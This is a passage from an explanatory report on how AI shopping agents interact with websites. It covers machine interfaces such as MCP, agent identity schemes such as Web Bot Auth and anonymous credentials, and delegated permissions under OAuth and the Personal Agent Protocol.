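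A machine interface can also do worse if it lacks a function that the task needs. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks, carried out either on the screen or through commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command agent 48.2%. After the researchers added missing commands, using the tests' own checks as a guide, the command agents' success rate rose to 69.3%. Screen agents did better on web tasks, where the page presents the steps in order. These results support the complaint by Lù and colleagues that APIs cover too few actions, but they also show how much work a complete interface would take.

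Tools don't always save text tokens either. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three agent designs on WebArena with and without tools, and all three generally used more tokens with them. The increase was largest for an agent with a very large library of API tools. Only one design needed fewer steps, and it had just a few fairly simple tools per site. Models had written some of the less useful tools in the test, so a shop's own developers might write better ones, but an agent would still have a lot to read if the shop offered 300 functions.

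One remedy is to let the model write a short program that calls several tools, so that the results do not have to go back to the model after every call. Cloudflare offers this as Code Mode. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary MCP, but tested only 10 of the 28 available servers because of the expense, particularly for tasks that used several servers and many tokens.

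### How many sites offer them

Very few sites advertise functions that an outside agent can call. Cloudflare scanned the web's 200,000 most visited domains, after removing categories such as ad servers, and released the results on April 17, 2026 (date from webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness*, 2026). Jesus and Morrison report that 3.9% of the sites could serve Markdown on request. Fewer than 15 sites in total had an MCP Server Card, a file that tells agents where to find a site's MCP server, or an API Catalog, a similar file for ordinary APIs.

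The second figure understates how many machine interfaces exist, because the scan looked for these two kinds of announcement and not for the interfaces themselves. The server card was still a draft, and a company can run an MCP server without publishing one. But an agent visiting an unfamiliar shop needs some way to find the server.

MCP is popular with developers. Dey and Viradecha put downloads of MCP software at more than 110 million a month. Much of its use is to connect a model to services that a company or developer has already chosen, such as a database, a Slack workspace or a GitHub account. Those connections don't help a user whose agent has to return a jacket to a shop it has never dealt with.

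Agents have also been slow to use the new formats. When Cloudflare tested seven agents in February 2026, only Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor, all programming tools, asked for Markdown by default. Cloudflare therefore gave each page of its technical documentation a second address that always returns Markdown. In Cloudflare's own test, an agent answering technical questions used 31% fewer text tokens with this documentation than with the average of other companies' sites, and reached the right answer 66% faster. The sites differed in content as well as format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Markdown.

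Some of the information an agent needs is not published in any format. *Get In, Decide, Prove* examined 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full price of a purchase at only 18, partly because the researchers' programs could not collect enough evidence from many of the others. One resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a compulsory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether the stay fit a fixed budget. An MCP server would also omit the tax unless the resort started disclosing it.

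### The Semantic Web and UDDI

The idea of a web that software can use directly dates back to at least 2001, when "The Semantic Web", an article in *Scientific American* by Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila, described a brother and sister arranging physiotherapy for their mother. The sister's agent looks up clinics, checks insurance, distance and ratings, compares free appointments with the family's calendars and proposes a plan. People now give this kind of errand to Muse.

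Software in 2001 could not extract the meaning of a clinic's web page, so the clinic would have to supply it in advance by describing itself in RDF, a format for simple statements such as "this clinic accepts this insurance". The statements would use terms from vocabularies that defined how concepts were related. An agent could then combine statements from different sites and draw conclusions from them.

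Most sites never published such data, and those that did had little reason to keep it accurate. Publishing it cost money immediately, but the agents that would use it did not yet exist. Human visitors never saw the data, so nobody complained when the opening hours in it were wrong. Some site owners also had a motive to lie, as Cory Doctorow argued in "Metacrap", an essay from the same year. Web pages already had a hidden field for keywords, which owners filled with popular but irrelevant search terms. Google confirmed in 2009 that its web search ignored the field.

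UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), which IBM, Microsoft and Ariba launched in 2000, was a directory of services that programs could call. A company would list its business, its category and the technical details of its services so that another company's software could find a supplier there and connect to it. But listing was voluntary, and entries went out of date. Companies also wanted to know a supplier and sign a contract before connecting their systems. And a program could not determine what a service was for from its technical description, so a developer still had to study it. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public directory in January 2006.

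Collections of MCP servers show some of the same neglect. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that most published servers do not start and respond without extra work. In the largest study it cites, researchers collected 64,611 servers and could test 37,288 of them (58%) after using AI agents to make repairs. Many of these servers are programs that people download and run themselves, so a broken one is more like an abandoned app than a shop's faulty returns service.

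One descendant of the Semantic Web, schema.org, did succeed. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011, and search engines gave pages that used it more prominent listings, with details such as prices and ratings. Shops therefore had a reason to add the data and keep it correct. So many shops labelled their products this way that the Mannheim researchers could stock their simulated shops with real offers. Ramanathan Guha, who helped create both RDF and schema.org, later developed NLWeb.

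Language models remove the need for everyone to agree on a vocabulary in advance. A model can read a description such as "Add a new item to the user's active todo list" and work out when to use the tool, even if no other site has a tool with that name. Models can also write much of the interface. When a site fails a check, Cloudflare's scanner supplies a prompt that the owner can give to a coding agent. WebMCP may also reduce the problem of neglected data, because a tool can call the same code as a button on the page, so human customers will notice if that code breaks. A misleading description of the tool could still go uncorrected.

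The same progress makes it less urgent for sites to do any of this. *Web$hell* is a program on the agent's side that converts ordinary pages into structured objects, using fixed rules based on the page's HTML. For a drop-down menu, it records the available options, the action of selecting one and the label that explains what the menu is for. Agents using the program achieved the best results on all six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues tried, at a similar or lower cost than other methods and without any changes to the sites. But when a site responds with a CAPTCHA instead of the page, the program has nothing to convert and reports a failed fetch.

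## The view that agents need an identity sites can check

Sites often challenge an agent because they can't tell who sent it. Cloudflare argued in a November 2026 position paper that hosted agents make this problem much worse. A shop can often recognise a returning customer's device or cookie, but when the customer sends Muse, the shop sees only Meta's computers. Unless Muse signs in to the customer's account, the shop can't offer a regular customer the usual discount. If somebody uses Muse to place fifty orders and cancel them all, the shop can't tell which user was responsible.

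A VPN passes on many people's traffic from one address, and a site that distrusts it can block it and ask visitors to switch it off. The paper argues that blocking intermediaries in this way "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", as Rijo reports. By Packer's count, agents are still far from a majority, so a typical shop that blocked every hosted agent today would probably lose few sales. The argument depends on agent traffic continuing to grow as it did this autumn.

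Under the paper's Intermediation Principle, the relationship between user and site, and each party's security duties, should continue when an intermediary acts between them. A site should therefore be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, just as it could a user who comes directly. It should also be able to recognise the agent and its operator, because an agent can do things that no person could.

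The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity, which makes sense because a newspaper needs to know far less about a reader than a bank does about a customer. It announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work to standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members, so it is unclear whether Meta and OpenAI, whose cooperation the plan needs, have joined.

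In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for shared systems outside the agent. They point out that training an agent to behave well does not assure a shop that some person will answer for it if a user tells it to break the law. The shared systems would have three functions: attributing actions to particular agents, users or other parties; shaping how agents interact with others; and detecting and remedying harm, for example by reversing a mistaken order. Identity belongs mainly to the first function, but the other two often depend on it. For example, a shop can't charge anyone for return postage until it knows whose agent sent back the wrong jacket.

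How much a site needs to know about an agent depends on why the site is identifying it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists several reasons, including deciding who is liable for a mistake, giving agents a more efficient service and keeping out attackers. A shop that wants to settle a dispute over a $60 jacket may need to find the agent's user. If the shop just wants to send agents Markdown instead of HTML, it only needs to know that the visitor is an agent.

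### Why the older signals work badly

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes what a site can learn from an ordinary request, none of which proves who is visiting. Every visitor has to send a network address. Browsers also send optional information, such as the User-Agent line, which is easy to copy. The site can note the time and the visitor's rough location.

A network address is harder to fake, but it doesn't correspond to one person. Sites already adjust their limits for this. A site that allows each visitor 10 requests per second might allow 100 from an address it believes several people share. With a hosted agent, the site has to guess whether the address serves ten people or ten thousand. A limit that is too low blocks honest customers, and one that is too high lets a single abusive user take up the whole allowance.

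Behaviour and device details are also less informative when the visitor is an agent. People differ in their devices and habits, but all the agents on one platform run the same software on the same kind of hardware. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to separate honest users from malicious ones. Sites usually respond to an attack by blocking its source, which here would block everyone on the platform, including the honest users.

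Even with a perfect test for automation, a site would still have to decide whom to admit. The 2026 post says, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A shop may welcome an agent that buys a jacket but want to exclude a person testing stolen cards by hand.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a common format for signing agents' requests with an operator's secret key. The operator publishes the matching public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its own website. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the directory's format. It also defines the Signature-Agent header (a labelled line of data sent with a web request), which gives the directory's location.

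Suppose an agent asks a shop for its returns page. The agent's software adds the Signature-Agent header and two others. One lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when it was signed, when the signature expires and which key was used. The other contains the signature, which the software computes with the secret key. In an example from Edge, a network company that sells protection against bots, the signature covers the name of the site and the location of the directory.

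The shop, or a network company that handles its traffic, reads the headers and fetches the public key from the operator's directory. It checks that the signature matches the key, has not expired and names this shop, so a signature made for another shop fails. An operator can also include a number that it never reuses, so the shop can reject a copy of an earlier request. If the checks succeed, the shop knows which operator it is dealing with and can admit, limit or refuse the agent.

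A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's secret key recently signed a request to this shop. Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, compares it to a passport, although the signature identifies only a platform and not a person. The shop does not learn whether the user approved the purchase or whether the agent misunderstood the page. In Edge's example, the signature doesn't cover what the agent typed into a form, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute over the size of a jacket.

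A signature also doesn't show that the operator is honest. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so a signature from an unfamiliar operator means little until the site has some experience with that operator. But signatures let the site build up that experience. If an operator's agents behave badly one week, the site can slow them down the next without also slowing a competitor that uses the same cloud provider.

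PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* dates the proposal to May 2025. The current specification grew out of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026). An IETF working group adopted it on September 1, 2026, according to the draft's IETF document history (2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is still a draft and may change. Web Bot Auth builds on a general method for signing web requests that is already a published standard.

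OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare were all signing requests from their platforms by April 2026, according to Cloudflare, although Web Bot Auth was not yet final. Edge checks these signatures too, so a site can use them without being Cloudflare's customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth (Cloudflare, 2025).

A signature makes an agent's stated identity more credible, but a merchant that wants no automated visitors will still refuse the agent. Browserbase concedes that its passport's usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

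### Acting against one user of a shared agent

A signature lets a shop block a whole platform, but if only one of the platform's thousand customers is abusing a discount, the block shuts out the rest too. Cloudflare does not want to solve this by extending Web Bot Auth to name individual users, which it calls an "unacceptable privacy risk".

Cloudflare's hashed user IDs identify the site's accounts instead. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that when someone signs in, Cloudflare hashes the contents of the username field, turning them into a scrambled string. The same username at the same shop always produces the same string, so the shop can follow that account's activity in its security tools. If one ID signs in from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes, the shop can investigate or block that account without affecting the agent's other users.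 Cloudflare does not log or store the username as part of this service.

The IDs are specific to each domain. A customer who uses the same email address at two shops has a different ID at each, so the shops can't compare IDs to find out whether they share a customer. Lee argues that blocking accounts also hinders abusers more than blocking addresses, because abusers can change addresses easily but need time and effort to create accounts that look credible.

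The method works only for visitors who sign in. Most agent requests go to product and search pages, many of which an agent can presumably open without an account. The ID also identifies the account, not who is using it. If an agent misreads its instructions and orders ten jackets, a shop that blocks the ID will also lock out the customer, unless it limits the block to visits from that agent.

Hashed user IDs are a Cloudflare product feature, not a proposed IETF standard. Lee announced them in early access for large customers that already pay for Cloudflare's bot management. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's November paper lists them among the controls customers can use against an abusive user of a shared agent.

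### Vouching for a visitor without naming them

Anonymous credentials would let a site limit a visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is. The basic version, Privacy Pass, works like a book of unmarked tickets. Suppose an agent's operator allows each user 100 tickets an hour. The user signs in with the operator, which confirms to an issuer that the user is within the limit, and the issuer signs the tickets. The agent then hands over one ticket with each request to a site. The site checks the signature and makes sure it hasn't already received that ticket. Once the tickets run out, the agent has to wait. If an operator gave out too many tickets, the issuer could stop trusting it.

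The tickets stay anonymous because the issuer signs them without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. In the RSA version, the issuer has a public key, made up of two numbers n and e, and a secret number d. If you raise a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, you get the original number back. The user's software picks a random ticket k and a random disguise r, and sends the issuer k·rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, kᵈ·r. The software divides by r, which leaves kᵈ, the issuer's signature on k. A site can check it by raising it to the power e and seeing whether k comes back. The issuer never saw k, so it can't connect the ticket with the user it signed for. (Real systems also encode k before signing, to prevent forgery.)

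Privacy Pass is a finished IETF standard, and Cloudflare handles billions of its tokens a day, mainly for privacy relays, which hide people's internet addresses from sites. But it is a poor fit for agents. The tokens add about half a kilobyte of traffic to each request, and a site can't cancel the remaining tokens of a user who starts to misbehave. An agent also can't safely show the same token at two sites, because the sites could then link the two visits.

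Cloudflare describes two newer schemes that address these weaknesses. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the agent carries a credential with a hidden balance. At each visit it proves the balance is above zero, and the site issues a new credential with an updated balance. The site controls the updates, so it can respond to bad behaviour. The agent has to finish one exchange before it starts the next, which is inconvenient for software that opens many pages at once. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) avoid that problem by letting an agent derive a fixed number of single-use tokens from one credential and use them in parallel.

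Both schemes rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In October 2025, the IETF's Privacy Pass group was still considering whether to adopt the schemes, and in April 2026 Cloudflare said it was still helping to develop them. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose another system with a similar aim, which would let sites limit wanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. No working group has adopted their July draft.

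Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) apply the idea to reputation. A shop where someone has bought clothes for years has good reason to think the customer is a real person. Galilee and colleagues explain that the shop could give the customer tokens, and the customer's agent could then present one at a shop it has never visited. The second shop would learn that another site vouches for the visitor without learning the visitor's name. This could help a hosted agent, which arrives without the user's history.

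Cloudflare announced PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, so it has support from major browser makers and a large shopping platform. But Search Engine Journal reported on June 22, 2026 that the rollout had not begun and had no announced date. A hosted agent would also need a way to obtain tokens that sites had issued to the user's own browser. New internet users and people who avoid accounts would have few sites to vouch for them. And a token based on a customer's past conduct doesn't show that the customer asked for a particular order.

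### The risk to anonymous browsing

The main privacy worry is that sites could use the information that makes an agent trustworthy to track its user. Flanagan points out that agents' requests can be more revealing than ordinary browsing. Visiting several airlines' websites reveals an interest in flying, but an agent's instructions might reveal that the person has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No single site needs all of that, but identifiers that work across sites would help someone piece it together.

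Cloudflare's own identity service can let sites link a user's visits. Introduced in August 2026, it gives a user a permanent web address as an identity, which the user can assign to various agents. Fortune (2026) reports that users can stay pseudonymous. But if a user's agents show the same pseudonym at a pharmacy, a bank and a job site, those sites can still link the visits. Hashed user IDs and anonymous credentials prevent this linking by design.

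Even anonymous credentials offer only partial protection. Cloudflare acknowledges that sites may still link visits through addresses, cookies, account details or timing. The credentials also don't hide a user from the operator of a hosted agent, such as Meta, whose computers carry out every step of a Muse errand.

Another concern is that sites may start to require proofs that were once optional. A token that now shows that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later show that they own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account. People with old phones or unusual software would then lose access. Cloudflare acknowledges this danger but replies that sites are already putting up barriers. It argues that without a private way to limit abuse, sites will require an account for everything, including free articles that people can now read without signing in.

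That is a reasonable argument for anonymous proofs over compulsory accounts. Cloudflare also proposes testing any new method by whether it would let anyone in the world build their own device or browser and still use the web. If a method fails, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". The test will protect people only if companies apply it to the systems they profit from.

This dispute stems from what Cloudflare calls a trilemma, in which access to the web can be any two of decentralized, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web today is mostly decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new identity. Signing in through a large company such as Google adds accountability, but the company learns where its users go. Cloudflare hopes that anonymous credentials will eventually provide all three, but says it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system.

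### Small operators and gatekeepers

Web Bot Auth is in principle open to everyone, so a student who builds an agent can publish a key just as Google does. But a small shop won't investigate thousands of unfamiliar keys, so it will probably rely on its network company's list of trusted agents.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects to how Cloudflare manages its list. To become a "Verified Bot" or "Signed Agent", an operator has to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an agent if its traffic drops off and restores it when the traffic returns. The article accepts that this is sensible quality control for paying customers, but calls the process gatekeeping. A new agent can struggle to reach a traffic threshold if sites won't admit it until it has done so. In a related post, Agent Community says that agents need portable ways to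 accept terms and show receipts, without a single point of control.

Cloudflare has since expanded its directory to include bad bots as well as good ones. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, an agent that abuses trust on the network will lose its verified status. This helps sites because a signature would mean little if misconduct had no consequences. But Cloudflare's network is so large that a mistaken removal could shut a small operator out of many sites.

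Galilee and colleagues reply that site owners can choose their own identity providers and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". They share the critics' fear that a few companies could control identity, search and payment on the web. Their reply is somewhat convincing for Web Bot Auth, because the specification is public, one of its authors works at Google and other companies can check the signatures.

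The reply is weaker for anonymous credentials. In the form Cloudflare described in 2025, ACT and ARC require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. A credential that Cloudflare issued would therefore work only at sites on Cloudflare's network. Versions that any site could check are possible but less efficient. If operators and sites choose the more efficient version, the largest network will have an advantage even though the standard is open.

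### Declaring conduct instead of identity

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that a site can use an identity system to learn who is visiting but not to decide whether to let them in. Bandara and colleagues take a different approach in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, where agents declare how they will behave and don't have to prove who they are. An agent might promise, for example, to make no more than one request per second and to keep no copies of the pages. Under this system, a small operator would not need to be on anyone's list, and users could stay anonymous.

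But a dishonest agent can make the same promises. A site can check some of them, such as the request rate, while the agent is visiting, but it can't see whether the agent keeps copies afterwards. And if the agent has no lasting identity, the site can't hold a broken promise against it next time. A declaration is more useful when the site can connect it to an operator with something to lose.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft to Web Bot Auth, combines the two approaches. It describes a file in which an operator publishes an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. If the card lists a rate of one request per second and the site receives fifty per second with valid signatures, the site can tell which operator exceeded its stated rate. However, the card describes the agent in general, so it doesn't show a shop whether a particular user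 agreed to spend $60 on a jacket.

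## The view that users need a way to give agents limited permission

A shop may know that a request comes from Meta's agent Muse, and trust Meta, but not know what the customer has allowed Muse to do. *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, the website of the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that Meta and the software company Sierra are leading, calls the current situation "all or nothing". Either a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do everything the customer can. Companies then put effort into detecting agents, and agents into avoiding detection.

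The designers propose levels between those extremes. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user has signed in, and take a booking only with the user's approval.

On this view, agents get stuck partly because giving them access to a user's whole account is too risky for both the user and the shop. An agent with permission only to handle returns could still send back the wrong jacket, but it couldn't redirect the next delivery. Limited permissions matter mostly towards the end of a task, because an agent that is still browsing product pages usually needs nothing from the user's account.

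### How OAuth works

People already give software limited permission through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without receiving the password. For example, a user can let a printing company access photos in an online album to make a book.

The printing company sends the user's browser to the album's own sign-in page with a list of the permissions it is requesting. OAuth calls these scopes, and each has a short label such as "photos:read". The user signs in and approves the list. The album then sends the browser back to the printing company with a one-time code, which the company's server exchanges for an access token. The server includes this token with every later request, and the album checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action. A token that covers only reading photos cannot be used to delete them.

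Access tokens usually expire quickly, often within an hour. The album may also issue a refresh token, which the printing company can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The user can end the arrangement on the album's settings page, which disables the refresh token. Because the album enforces the limits, they hold even if the printing company's software goes wrong.

### What agents add

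OAuth suits the printing company because its task is fixed before the user sees the approval page, but an agent's task may not be. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports that Muse can accept an open-ended goal, make a plan and work on it without further prompting. Meta's examples include lowering a bill and selling a car for more money. Nobody can list in advance the scopes such a goal requires, so the agent can either ask for broad access at the start or go back to the user whenever the plan changes.

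Agents also work for longer. Meta designed Muse to be more proactive and long-running than a typical chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A user who asks an agent to buy a jacket on Monday may have bought one in town by Thursday, while the agent still has a working refresh token, a credential that lets it renew its access.

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents. To arrange a trip, it might use one agent to watch prices and another to pay. The price-watcher does not need to spend money, but if the main agent passes on its own token, the price-watcher can do everything the main agent can. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard based on OAuth, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards are adequate for simple cases within one organisation, but have gaps where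 agents cross between organisations, work unattended or delegate to other agents.

Finally, a site needs a way to distinguish the agent from the user. If an agent signs in with the user's password, the shop's records show only that the customer ordered ten jackets. Block's *Who's Asking* describes how the payments company handles this internally. When an engineer asks an agent to investigate a fault, the agent exchanges the engineer's short-lived sign-in token for one that identifies both the engineer and the agent. Each internal service can then treat the agent's requests differently from the engineer's own.

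Block calculates the agent's permissions as the overlap of two sets:

what the agent may do = what the user may do now ∩ what the user has agreed to delegate to this agent

If an engineer has the right to release new software but doesn't delegate it, the agent can't release anything. If the engineer delegates the right and later loses it, the agent loses it too. Without a record of consent, the agent can do nothing. Block also checks consent again whenever the agent renews its token, to account for users who change their minds.

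Block can do this because it controls the sign-in system, the record of consent and the services that check it. Meta and a small shop have no such shared system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a version that could work between organisations by extending OAuth and OpenID's sign-in standard. One token would identify the user, another the agent, and a delegation token would link the two and state the agent's limits. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise their actions.

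### A jacket return under the Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, applies OAuth to the relationship between a user's agent and a company. In the demonstration on its website, a user asks an agent called Atlas to return a jacket to a fictional shop, Manzanita Supply, because the jacket isn't warm enough.

Atlas first fetches `poppy.json`, a file the shop publishes at a standard location on its site. The file gives the shop's name, the address of its sign-in server, the scopes an agent can request and the ways an agent can interact with the shop. Manzanita handles returns through its own AI agent, so the file includes that agent's address. Atlas also fetches a description of the sign-in server and checks that the description lists Manzanita's domain. An impostor that copied the shop's file would fail this check because it couldn't add its own domain to the real server's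 list.

Atlas then opens a session without signing in. In such a session, an agent can check stock or ask about the returns policy (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). The session still identifies the agent. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the protocol in which the agent signs its requests and each company sees a different ID for the same user, as with Cloudflare's hashed IDs.

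When the shop needs to see the order, the user signs in on Manzanita's own page and chooses what access to grant, so Atlas does not need the password. A company can also let the agent sign in with the user's email and password, which is convenient but gives the agent the password. Charles's software reduces the danger by keeping the email and password away from the AI model.

In the October draft, the user could grant read access, write access or both. Atlas would need read access to find the jacket in the account and write access to start the return. Version 1.0, released in November, lets each company name its own scopes. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces an example from the specification in which `orders:read` covers viewing orders and returns, `orders:write` covers exchanging or returning items, and `addresses` covers the user's saved addresses. Atlas could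 request only the first two for the return. The file also contains hints about each scope, including one that marks changes to orders as irreversible.

One session covers the shop's API, its web pages and conversations with its agent. For API calls and conversations, Atlas sends a short-lived signed token. If Atlas has to use a web page, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the shop sets its own cookie. The shop can then apply the user's limits on every page. Atlas can therefore use the web pages when the API lacks a function, but the shop may have to do a lot of work to support this. If its pages check only whether someone has signed in, it would have to add checks on what that person's agent may do.

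After sign-in, Atlas keeps its access until the user or the shop revokes it.

### From announcement to version 1.0

Sierra, which sells companies AI agents for customer service, and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on October 6, 2026. Their partners were Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, although Sierra's and Meta's own lists differed slightly. Three days later, Sierra published a first draft and named 35 more partners. These included OpenAI, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard, but Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on any list, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), a page on poppy.md, an independent tracker that checked the announcements on October 11. The site's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) notes that a second protocol for customer consent, called PACT, appeared on the same day as Poppy. PACT is unrelated to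 Cloudflare's Private Access Control Tokens, which have the same initials.

The Poppy protocol went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane (2026) in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. Sierra released version 1.0 on November 13. By then it was enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page of posts by the company's co-founder. Shopify automatically publishes a Poppy file for each of its merchants, who operate in more than 175 countries, according to 葉 (2026) in *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接*. Muse now looks for a Poppy file first at every site it visits.

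This is unusually fast for a web standard. By comparison, hardly any of the sites that Cloudflare scanned in April advertised an MCP server or an API catalogue. Most of the difference came from Meta's users and Shopify's shops.

The speed also caused compatibility problems. On November 17, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a financial technology company that offers banking services, and found that all four still used draft 0.4. The specification makes 0.4 and 1.0 incompatible, so an agent that supports only 1.0 can't use those files. Four files are a tiny sample, but Shopify generates its merchants' files automatically, so many other shops probably had the same problem that week.

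More than 100 companies had joined as design partners by November, but they differ in how much they let agents do. Mercury lets agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers. Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and retrieve a booking with its number and the passenger's surname, but it was still developing a way to complete a purchase within the conversation. In its announcement, Sierra also listed Synchrony, a consumer finance company, among the live examples, although it said only that Synchrony was exploring how agents could help people find products.

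Version 1.0 was released without push notifications, signed approvals or payments tied to an approval, though all three were planned. Without notifications, the shop can't alert Atlas that the refund is late, so Atlas has to keep checking. Until signed approvals are added, neither side has a standard way to prove what the user accepted.

### Rules that a site publishes but does not enforce

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues, much as Poppy's designers do, that sites now have to choose between blocking all automated visitors and building sign-in systems that many small sites can't afford. The paper proposes a cheaper remedy, a file called `agent-permissions.json` in which a site lists what agents may do on its pages. It is modelled on robots.txt, the file that sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

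Each rule in the file allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page, sometimes with conditions. A forum could let agents click "Post" at most ten times an hour. A shop could let them fill in a return form but require a person's confirmation before they click "Place order". For behaviour that no single button controls, such as sending direct messages to other users, the site can write instructions in ordinary language. The file can also direct agents to an API or MCP server, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

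The agent's own software has to apply these rules. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library that lets the agent's browser check each click against the file and block any that the site forbids. This works even if the model misinterprets the rule. The instructions in ordinary language are less dependable, because the software can only add them to the model's prompt. The operator, or a user who runs their own agent, can switch off both the checks and the added instructions.

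Marro and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement because many small sites couldn't run the necessary systems, and the methods for catching violators will keep changing. They expect most agents to comply, as the large search engines do with robots.txt, so that sites can concentrate on blocking the rest. They acknowledge that scrapers often ignore robots.txt because their interests conflict with the site's. A shopping agent is more like a search engine, since its operator wants shops to keep admitting it. The comparison is weaker for sites that depend on advertising, for which the paper recommends other arrangements.

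A manifest contains only the site's wishes, not the user's. A site can use one to tell every agent to ask before placing an order, but the file can't show that a particular customer authorized a return and not a change of address. Under Poppy, the shop can refuse a request outside the scopes the customer granted. The manifest's main advantage is cost, and Shopify has reduced that advantage for its merchants by publishing their Poppy files for them. For a small library or a village sports hall with its own booking page, a manifest may still be the only realistic option.

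### Spending $60 on a jacket

The user in the running example wanted to return one jacket and spend up to $60 on another. Poppy's original read and write scopes couldn't express either limit. The scopes that companies name themselves in version 1.0 are more precise, but `orders:write` in the published example would still let an agent return everything the customer had bought that season. It also doesn't limit how much the agent can spend.

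The designers reply that the protocol provides a base for extensions. Charles's software, written for the October draft, includes one called Operations. The shop proposes a specific action, such as selling a medium green jacket for $58 including postage, and the user approves that exact version. If the postage then goes up, the shop has to issue a new version, which the old approval doesn't cover. The agent confirms the approved version, and the shop carries it out at most once, which prevents duplicate orders. A user can instead approve a standing permission with limits on each term.

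Other designs put the limit in the permission itself. *DAAP* (2026), an internet draft from March, defines scopes with a resource, an action and an optional constraint, which a shop could use to set a maximum price. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an app ask for permission to make one payment of a stated amount to a stated company. Expressing a price limit is therefore not technically hard, but shops and agents still have to agree on what the limit includes.

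However, a limit at one shop doesn't restrict the agent's total spending. If the user connects the agent to three shops with a $60 limit at each, the agent can spend $180 without breaking any shop's rule. Only the agent's operator or whoever handles the payment sees all three orders, so a total limit has to be set with one of them, for example in a payment mandate.

Some conditions can't go into a scope because a shop's server can't check them, such as whether a jacket is warm enough for this user. South and colleagues suggested translating a user's instructions into formal rules that software can enforce. But a model would have to do much of the translation, and it could misread "warm" or "about $60" just as it could while shopping.

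### Approvals that nobody reads

More precise permissions tend to mean more prompts for the user. Suppose an agent shopping for a jacket visits three shops, and each needs one sign-in and two approvals. The user has to respond nine times, and might have bought the jacket faster without the agent.

People also pay little attention to such requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed a phone app. Users then had to accept the whole list or give up the app, so they had little reason to study it. Poppy lets the user choose, but that may not help much. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept whatever a company recommends, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard". If a shop's sign-in page pre-ticks `orders:write`,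 most of its customers will probably grant it.

Poppy reduces the number of questions by requiring no sign-in for tasks such as checking stock. The hints in the file could also help an agent ask only about changes that can't be undone. Turkish Airlines, for example, lets an agent look for a business-class upgrade but asks the user to approve it before payment. A standing permission goes further by replacing many small questions with one larger one, but the user then has to think about purchases that haven't come up yet.

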